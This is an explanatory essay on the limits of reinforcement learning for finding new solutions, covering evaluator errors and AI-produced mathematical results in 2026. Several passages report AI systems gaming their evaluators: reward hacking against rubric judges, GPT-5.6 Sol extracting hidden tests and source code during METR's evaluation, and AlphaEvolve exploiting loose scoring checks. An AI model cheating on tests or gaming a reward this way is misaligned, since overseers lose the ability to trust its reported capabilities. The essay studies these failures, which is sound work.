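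Their simplest example is a lock that opens after ten correct choices in a row, each between two actions. Any mistake sends the agent back to the start. A small network that was given its current position learned the sequence within 30,000 training steps. A network that was given only its past actions had not opened the lock after 800,000. The first had to learn the right action for ten positions, while the second had to identify the same position from many different histories.

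They then trained Qwen3-4B both ways, using the same RL algorithm, on three kinds of puzzle, including Sokoban and Futoshiki. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes to marked squares. In Futoshiki, the player fills a grid with numbers that must satisfy greater-than signs.

| Puzzle | Accuracy with the history of actions | Accuracy with the current state |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Sokoban | 2.5% | 76.1% |
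| Futoshiki | 0.2% | 75.0% |

The differences in Sokoban and Futoshiki are very large, but showing the model the board also saves it some work. A model given only a list of moves has to reconstruct the board before it can choose the next move. Seeing the board probably makes correct solutions more common before RL begins, so RL has more successes to learn from. The method may therefore avoid the coverage problem rather than show that RL can overcome it.

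Finding a rarely tried solution also depends on having a good summary of the situation. A puzzle has an exact one, and in programming the current code and its test results come close. Yuan and Xie suggest that in mathematics the state could be the set of results proved so far. The equivalent for a novel or a business plan is much less clear.

### Amplifying, composing and acquiring

Qu proposes ordering these cases by two measurements taken before RL. One is how often the model produces a complete solution within a realistic number of attempts. The other is how reliably it performs each step when told which step to take.

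| Case | What the model can do before RL | What RL is likely to do | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | Every step, and sometimes the whole solution | Make the solution more reliable | More RL |
| Composing | Every step, but almost never the whole solution | Succeed only if some training attempts do | Combined examples, easier problems or rewards along the way |
| Acquiring | Not every step | Little or nothing | Teaching the missing step first |

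Many of the benchmark problems Yue and colleagues used belong in the first row, and Yuan and colleagues' string functions belong in the second.

Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Three small language models learned to perform both almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts each. RL left two of the models at zero and raised the third, Gemma-3-1B, to 48% at the first attempt. According to the training logs, Gemma improved because it already produced complete solutions, though very rarely. Before RL, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

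A small number of examples of the operations in combination changed the outcome for the other two. With 100 examples, Qwen3-1.7B solved 6% of the problems at the first attempt, and RL raised this to 45%. With 300 examples, it solved 75% before RL and 99% after. The examples made complete solutions common enough for RL to reinforce them.

Models that had learned only one of the operations solved nothing before or after RL, as expected in the acquiring case. But when these models also saw 300 combined examples, RL raised their accuracy to between 17% and 40%, even though before RL they still almost always failed at the second operation on its own. They had evidently learned to use it within a longer solution without being able to perform it separately. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show whether measuring the steps improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions.

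The boundaries also depend on what counts as a step. If each token is a step, a language model already has every step it needs to write any proof, so every failure would be one of composition. The same failure might mean that the model lacks a step if we count whole mathematical techniques as steps. A larger budget can also let an unchanged model find a solution, as happened in the puzzle world.

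### A wall or a cost?

When a solution has any probability above zero, RL is limited by the number of attempts it needs to find and learn it. That number is inversely proportional to the probability, at least at first. With groups of 16 and the puzzle world's threshold of 35 successful groups, RL would need about 350,000 attempts for a solution that appears once in 10,000, and about 35 million for one that appears once in a million. Making 35 million attempts would take a lot of compute, but it is conceivable for short problems with a fast automatic check.

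The number of attempts needed becomes impractically large because probabilities multiply. If a solution depends on ten unusual decisions and the model makes each one 10% of the time, it will succeed about once in 10 billion attempts, and getting 35 successful groups would take about 350 billion attempts. If an evaluator could confirm each decision as the model made it, finding the solution would take an average of 100 tries.

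When a problem is unsolved, it is hard to confirm that a step leads toward a solution. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but nobody knows in advance which valid steps belong to the eventual proof. Easier problems that require the same skill may therefore be the best source of reward. RL is most likely to find an unusual solution when the parts of that solution are already useful for other problems, and least likely when the model must make a long series of correct choices before it gets any reward.

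## Does the evaluator set a limit of its own?

When a model finds an unusual solution, RL will reinforce it only if the evaluator gives it a high score. If the evaluator is a person, or a model trained on people's ratings, the system may never get past the limits of human judgement, however well it searches.

### Scores given in advance

Silver and Sutton object to "human prejudgement", their term for having an expert rate an action before anyone has seen its consequences. They argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater fails to appreciate.

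RL can also remove such a strategy from a model that already has it. Suppose a tutoring system uses two methods equally often. The familiar one works for 60% of pupils and the odd-looking one for 80%, but teachers who read the lesson plans give the familiar one 0.7 and the odd-looking one 0.4. If these scores are the reward and the penalty β is 0.1, ideal training multiplies the odds in favour of the familiar method by exp(0.3/0.1), or about 20, so the system would use the better method only about 5% of the time.

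Silver and Sutton would instead use grounded rewards, which come from measured consequences. They could score an AI tutor by its pupils' exam results, and an agent that tries to slow global warming by measured carbon dioxide levels. People can still supply grounded rewards by reporting what happened to them. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

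### Recognising more than one can produce

The usual reply is that people often recognise good work they could not have done themselves. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei gives the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, but which anyone can quickly check is working. Raters who can recognise much better work than they can produce may still limit a system, but at a level well above their own work. Sometimes checking is harder than producing. Wei points out that anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it is good for people.

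Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much language models gain from checking their own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

where f is the model that generates answers, g is the model that checks them, and J is the average true score. The checker described earlier, which raised the share of correct solutions from 30% to 79%, has a gap of 49 percentage points.

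On small sudoku puzzles, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters got 9% of its answers right. When it checked its own answers, 26% of the ones it accepted were right. Smaller models in the same family gained nothing from checking, even though checking a sudoku takes only a few comparisons. On trivia questions, no model in the family gained as much as one percentage point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact or didn't, so checking adds little.

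They also trained models on the answers those models had accepted, then repeated the process. The gap nearly disappeared within two or three rounds. Pass@k rose when k was small but fell when k was large, perhaps because the models could not recognise correct but rare answers, which matter most for originality.

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) did find a gap for facts. The researchers taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models could tell the right cure from a wrong one before they could name it. This is compatible with the result in *Mind the Gap* because Davidson and colleagues supplied the answers to be judged, whereas the models in *Mind the Gap* judged their own, and a model that never generates the right cure can't pick it out. The models could also accept outdated answers. After the researchers changed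 a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave only the new answer but accepted both.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of 15 models judging each other's solutions, found something close to the failure that Silver and Sutton describe. Judges wrongly rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder. They tended to work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems 39% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in that working. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65% as judges became more capable, compared with 50% for guessing.

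### Rare answers need a strict evaluator

Rejecting some good answers is a small problem if the model can try again, but accepting bad answers is much more serious when good ones are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is good, and the evaluator accepts 95% of good answers and 1% of bad ones. Out of a million attempts, it accepts 95 of the 100 good answers and 9,999 of the bad ones, so less than 1% of what it accepts is good. If it instead accepts only one in a million bad answers, it accepts the same 95 good answers and about one bad one, so about 99% of what it accepts is good.

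The general rule is

odds that an accepted answer is good = odds before checking × (share of good answers accepted / share of bad answers accepted)

The table gives the share of accepted answers that are good when the evaluator accepts 95% of good ones.

| Bad answers accepted | Half of attempts are good | 1 in 100 is good | 1 in 10,000 is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 49% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 91% | 9% |
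| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 49% |
| 1 in a million | above 99.99% | 99.99% | 99% |

Evaluator errors limit originality much more than competence. An evaluator that accepts 1% of bad answers is excellent for routine work, but nearly useless for a solution that the model tries only once in 10,000 attempts, because RL would reinforce about 100 bad answers for every good one.

Proof checkers belong near the bottom of the table. They accept essentially no invalid proofs, although someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Software tests are less strict. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests and ran them on a much larger set of hidden tests. Of these programs, the ones written by weaker models failed the hidden tests more often.

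More attempts do not fix the problem of wrong programs passing the tests. If a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and 5% of its wrong programs pass, then 69% of the programs that pass are correct, however many it writes. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt will always be more accurate. Stroebl and colleagues found real pairs of models that fit this pattern. When they also penalized programs with hidden bugs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because wrong programs tend to pass the tests more often on problems that need many attempts.

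They consider wrongful rejections less of a problem, unless the evaluator rejects every correct solution. They are unsure whether this happens in practice. Silver and Sutton in effect claim that it does, whenever raters don't appreciate the correct solution.

Wei generalises from such cases to a "verifier's law" that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what counts as a good solution, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely tracks quality, and the score can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Mathematics and programming have most of these properties, which helps explain why AI has progressed fastest there. A proof checker can score millions of attempts and remains reliable when few of them are good.

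Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has so far solved them. But as he notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular, so benchmarks are weak evidence about progress on tasks that are hard to check. Being easy to check also doesn't make a task solvable. Anyone can check the prime factors of a huge number by multiplying them, but that doesn't give a model a reasonable chance of finding them. Wei restricts the law to solvable tasks, and whether RL can solve a task depends largely on coverage.

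### How training finds the evaluator's mistakes

The table assumes that the evaluator's error rate stays fixed. During training it can rise, because the model changes its answers in whatever way raises the score. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks a model judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

An evaluator's bias includes preferences for long answers, flattery and answers containing assurances that they are correct. Noise tends to average out over many attempts, but bias doesn't, so a model can raise its score either by improving its answers or by exploiting the bias. Exploiting the bias is reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure.

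If the evaluator's bias and the quality of answers varied independently and by the same amount, about half of the apparent improvement from picking high-scoring answers would be bias, but quality would still rise. Quality usually falls only when the two conflict. For example, a longer answer may score higher while adding false claims.

Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observed such a fall. They studied reward models, which learn to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have been impractical, so a "gold" reward model took the place of people, and the researchers trained other reward models on its preferences. They then optimised answers against these imperfect copies and measured the gold score. When the copy picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

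R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selection has moved the output away from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the copy. The gold score rises at first, peaks when d is α/2β, and is back where it started at twice that distance, while the copy's own score keeps rising. RL also produced a rise followed by a decline. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the same pattern appears in methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model.

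Developers can stop training at the peak, but to find it they need a better evaluator than the one they are training against. The experiment also treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it measures the harm from copying a judge imperfectly but can't test whether the judge was right.

Evaluator errors can also make it hard to tell how capable a finished model is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

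| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | above 270 hours | |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond others in software and research. The first and last rows differ by a factor of at least 24, so the choice of scoring rule matters more than most differences between models. These tests can't show that RL taught GPT-5.6 Sol to cheat, though training on tests with loopholes would reward that behaviour. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

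A check can be exact and still leave part of the output unscored. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, used RL to train small models on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only the final answer. On 19 of them, the answer came to depend less on the model's written reasoning, and on 17 it became harder for another model to work out the answer from that reasoning. The argument people read to judge a difficult answer may therefore have had little to do with the answer. Adding a reward for useful and complete reasoning fixed much of this without reducing accuracy.

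### Rubrics and model judges

Many tasks have no proof checker or test suite. A common way to grade answers to them is to give a model judge a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question. A medical rubric might give three points for recommending the right drug and two for warning about a dangerous interaction, so an answer that did only the first would score 60%.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions in this way. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. The researchers also had three frontier models from different companies grade the answers, only for comparison. At each checkpoint, they counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met but that all three frontier models judged unmet.

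| Training judge | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, medicine | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Late in training, the model with the weaker judge mostly learned to get credit it didn't deserve. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, its score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model with the stronger judge kept improving. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed points that were missing from the answer, or gave credit just for being on topic.

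The rubrics also left things out, and a stronger judge did not solve that problem. Frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the answers from before RL when they graded overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Models grading without a rubric may have biases of their own, but a rubric that rewards medical answers for mentioning everything will plausibly produce answers that include too much.

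Researchers have tried several fixes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and the score on the training questions stayed close to that of ordinary training. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before RL begins.

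Another option is to combine judges. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, used dozens of model judges and reward models to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They estimated each judge's accuracy, mostly from how it agreed with the others, and gave more accurate judges more weight. The chosen answers averaged 87.7% on tests of mathematics and reasoning, about the same as o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers use "generation-verification gap" differently, to mean the share of problems on which the model produced a correct answer but the judges failed to pick it.

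Combining judges could, in theory, make them strict enough to pick out rare good answers. If three judges each accept 1% of bad answers, and their errors are independent, all three will accept only one bad answer in a million. But suppose the other two also accept a tenth of the bad answers that the first accepts. Together they would accept one bad answer in 1,000, and when one attempt in 10,000 is good, only about 8% of what they accept would be good. Voting among weak chess players fails in the same way when they make the same blunder. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their two judges made similar mistakes, which suggests that real judges' errors are far from independent.

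### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If AI systems become better than people at some kind of work, every human rater will be weaker at it than the system they supervise. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested an analogous case by fine-tuning GPT-4 on error-prone answers from a model at about the level of GPT-2. They calculated how far this GPT-4 "student" closed the gap between its weak supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct answers scores 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has closed half the gap.

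The students generally outperformed their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 when its training also encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. It did much worse when a weak supervisor trained it to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, which is the skill an evaluator needs. GPT-4 had already read a lot of human text about tasks like these, so the weak labels may mainly have shown it which of its existing abilities to use. The researchers acknowledged that future systems might not have such text to learn from for tasks no person can do.

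Later studies of weak judges are less encouraging. In *Mind the Gap*, filtering a larger model's answers with a smaller one did not reliably improve them. Zhou and colleagues found that one reason is that strong models' mistakes are harder to detect. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong mathematics solutions, but only 17% of a strong model's. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models argued consistently from an early mistake. A more capable student did not make better use of a poor judge either. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced their 7-billion-parameter model with ones of 14 and 32 billion, undeserved credit from GPT-4o-mini grew by about the same amount.

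The results may differ because of how the student is exposed to the supervisor's errors. GPT-4 learned from a fixed set of labels and could ignore errors that didn't fit a simple pattern. In RL, the model writes the answers that the judge scores, so training repeatedly rewards answers the judge overrates.

### The price of a grounded reward

A grounded reward avoids the rater's prejudices, but it may be slow, expensive and noisy. For example, if a drug reduces the risk of dying within five years from 10% to 8%, the standard sample-size formula gives about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The score from that trial arrives after five years, whereas RL on mathematics may use thousands of scored attempts in a day.

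A trial also isn't very strict by the standard of the worked example. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one in 40 useless drugs will appear to work. If one candidate in 10,000 worked and all of them went to trial, only about 0.3% of those that passed would actually work. Drug developers avoid this by testing only candidates that laboratory and animal evidence already supports. Somebody has to decide which evidence is convincing, so the grounded reward is practical only with some prejudgement.

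Faster measurements are available, such as the heart rate and sleep data that Silver and Sutton suggest for a health assistant, but a model can exploit these too. In the late 1980s, American researchers tested drugs for irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Two of the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients taking either one died more often than those taking a placebo. An RL system rewarded for a regular heartbeat would have learned to prescribe these two drugs.

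Silver and Sutton propose letting users correct the reward, as in their fitness example. This brings human judgement back, though only after people have experienced the results. It should work well for tiredness or pain, which users can feel, but users can't tell whether a treatment has prevented a stroke they might have had in 20 years.

Laboratory science is usually faster than medicine, and researchers can often run a cheap check before an expensive one. Silver and Sutton suggest scoring new materials with a simulator that estimates properties such as tensile strength. If 100 of a million candidates were good, a simulator that accepted 95% of good materials and 1% of bad ones would pass on 95 good candidates and 9,999 bad ones, reducing the laboratory's work by 99%. If the laboratory test had the same error rates and its errors were independent, 90 good materials and 100 bad ones would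 remain, and a repeat by another laboratory would leave about 86 good and one bad. However, if the simulator underrates an unfamiliar class of materials because its physics is wrong, it will reject good ones before any laboratory has tested them, just as a human rater might.

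## Have AI systems found results that no person had?

New results from AI systems should be easiest to confirm in mathematics, because a proof checker is the strictest evaluator available. By late November 2026, AI systems had produced or helped to produce several new mathematical results, including answers to two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. For some of these results, it is harder to tell how much people contributed than whether the result is correct.

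### How to check that a result is new

Crediting a discovery to a machine requires a literature search, independent verification and an account of what people contributed. They may have chosen the problem, suggested the approach or included part of the solution in the prompt.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more, but OpenAI had not searched the literature adequately. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". His site lists a problem as "open" if he personally doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed.

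Finding those papers was useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that literature search was the most immediate use of AI in his field. But people had already found the solutions. The episode shows that even when an expert lists a problem as open, a literature search is needed to check whether it has been solved.

### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which the company described in *Nature* in 2025, learns mathematics much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go, with the proof checker Lean in place of the game's rules. A proof in Lean is a series of commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones. For example, the induction tactic replaces the goal of proving a statement for every whole number with two others, proving it for zero and proving that if it holds for a number, it also holds for the next.

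Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it starts from human text, code and formal proofs. It then improves by repeating these steps:

1. A language model translates problems from ordinary mathematical language into Lean, which provides millions of formal statements to practise on.
2. A network looks at the current goal, proposes tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains.
3. A tree search follows the promising tactics. Lean carries out each one and either returns the new goals or rejects it.
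4. When the search proves or disproves the statement, training makes the tactics that worked more likely.

AlphaProof can learn even from a mistranslated problem, because disproving a false statement is also useful practice. For a very hard problem, it generates many variants, such as special cases, and trains on those before returning to the original. The variants provide rewards when the original gives none.

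AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days, far longer than contestants have. The organisers already had solutions to all six, so this was evidence of skill but not of new knowledge.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, looks for mathematical objects with high scores. Tao and his colleagues explain in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that it is not a general-purpose solver, and that it mainly suits problems where the goal is to construct something with good numerical properties. It works as follows:

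1. A person writes a program that scores any proposed solution, and supplies a simple program to start from.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far, with their scores, and proposes changes.
3. A computer runs the changed programs and scores the results.
4. The system keeps the best ones, along with some that are merely different, and puts them into later prompts.

AlphaEvolve often evolves a program that searches for an object, rather than evolving the object itself. The language model's weights stay fixed, so everything the system learns about a problem is in the stored programs. This counts as learning from experience under Silver and Sutton's broad definition, but it doesn't make the language model better at the next problem.

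AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve's takes 48 and works for complex numbers. That saves only 2%, but the method can also be applied to blocks of a larger matrix, and to blocks within those blocks, and the saving grows with each level. With ten levels, enough for a matrix with about a million rows, it needs 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that across 54 combinations of matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve matched the best known method in 38, improved on it in 14 and fell short in two.

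Tao and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours, so the researchers could cover far more problems than they could have by hand.

Some of the failures came from the scoring programs. If a program allowed small numerical errors, AlphaEvolve could exploit them to get a high score for an invalid construction, so the researchers had to write stricter checks. It also did poorly on some problems about prime numbers, where it made little use of their structure even when experts gave it hints. Finding a better construction also doesn't show that it is the best possible, which usually requires a proof.

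### Open problems on a fixed list

Developers announce their successes, so a list of problems chosen in advance better shows how often a model succeeds. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set contains 68 open problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved two of them (3%) on a fixed budget and reportedly five (7%) over all attempts. Even two solutions are results that no person is known to have found, provided the literature search was thorough.

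A few months earlier, in May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a better-known Erdős problem, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The problem, the unit distance conjecture, concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The article calls this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

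### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases move. The prize question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time (a blow-up). OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had proved that a blow-up can occur.

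In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches, and its core shrinks as it spins faster. An outside force acts on the fluid. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, several terms in the equations become very large but cancel out, so the force can stay smooth. Clay's official problem statement allows such a force, but the more natural question of whether a fluid can blow up without an outside force remained open.

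OpenAI began the attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It set the model to work on all six that were still open. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The number of agents (copies of the model that worked separately and exchanged messages) grew from about 100 to as many as 10,000, and they found the proof after 88 hours. That is at most about a century of work for one agent. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens on Navier-Stokes, which NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) puts at $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

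GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians generally believe the result because the code compiled. But he said the 166-page paper was not written for humans and, as of September, did not teach mathematicians much.

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two solutions. The evidence is therefore much stronger for the solution in the code than for the one in the paper. Clay has said that the problem has "apparently been settled", but it won't consider awarding a prize until a solution has been in print for two years, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number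 puzzle & fluid equations*.

People had already come close. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected this to be the next Millennium problem solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year, with help from both companies' models. The night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster said they had found a blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. Their work built on an approach that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa pioneered, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

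Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their drafts in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on them. In its first public answer, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's unpublished work and that the two proofs differed significantly. It said it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI later said that an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system. Buckmaster told NPR he still believes OpenAI had a tip about the pair's approach.

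Outsiders cannot check either account. Even if OpenAI is right, the rumour gave it a reason to spend millions of dollars on the search. But a rumour that two unnamed problems had been solved would have given the agents no mathematical help. If the agents received nothing more, the proof is largely the system's own work, based on the published literature.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) identifies the model as the one that had solved Navier–Stokes. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. This is about one group of results for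 every 11 problems, although some groups may answer several. The average result took as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, far less than the Navier–Stokes solution did.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI revised another 14 to correct proofs, statements and citations. The company says it found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding them.

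By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results that Lean has not checked.

Reviewing them is slow because many are hard to read. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He told her that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

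Number theorists have closely studied one of the most important results, a claimed proof by OpenAI's model of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full Riemann hypothesis is that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's claimed proof is of a weaker statement, that none has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how far the number of primes up to x can stray from the standard estimate. Leaving out slower-growing factors, the weaker statement limits the error to about x^(7/8), compared with x^(1/2) under the full hypothesis. When x is 10^16, those limits are about 10^14 and 10^8.

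Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this result. The proof connects old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relies in part on techniques that Radziwiłł and Dunn pioneered.

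OpenAI claimed three more results on 26 October. It released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a geometric problem about rotating a thin needle in very little space, for any number of dimensions. It also released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain logic problem. The third result is half of another Millennium problem, showing that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. The other half, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles (the mass gap), remains open.

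OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess the Yang–Mills proof. They checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. They do not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. OpenAI had not released that version when Mint published *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped formulate the official problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He knows of no comparable groundwork for the mass gap and guesses that a solution is far off.

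### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, which nobody could read in full. The next day, a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it after four checks:

1. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
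2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the file. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

These checks leave very little room for error, but they can't show who contributed which ideas. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge said he had chosen the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admitted he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. The proof is therefore a joint result, with Alpöge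 supplying the direction and Claude apparently doing much of the mathematics.

Alessandro Maria Masullo, an independent mathematician, may also have had a proof. Understanding AI reports that he wrote a 900-page draft without AI and shared it with others months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft was incomplete at the time of the announcement, and mathematicians are still checking it. His approach is completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, according to a press report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* If his draft is correct, Alpöge and Claude's proof would still be new, but it would not clearly be the first.

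Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up without any outside force. Nobody else can fully check it until they release the numerical data that a key step depends on.

### How OpenAI trained its model

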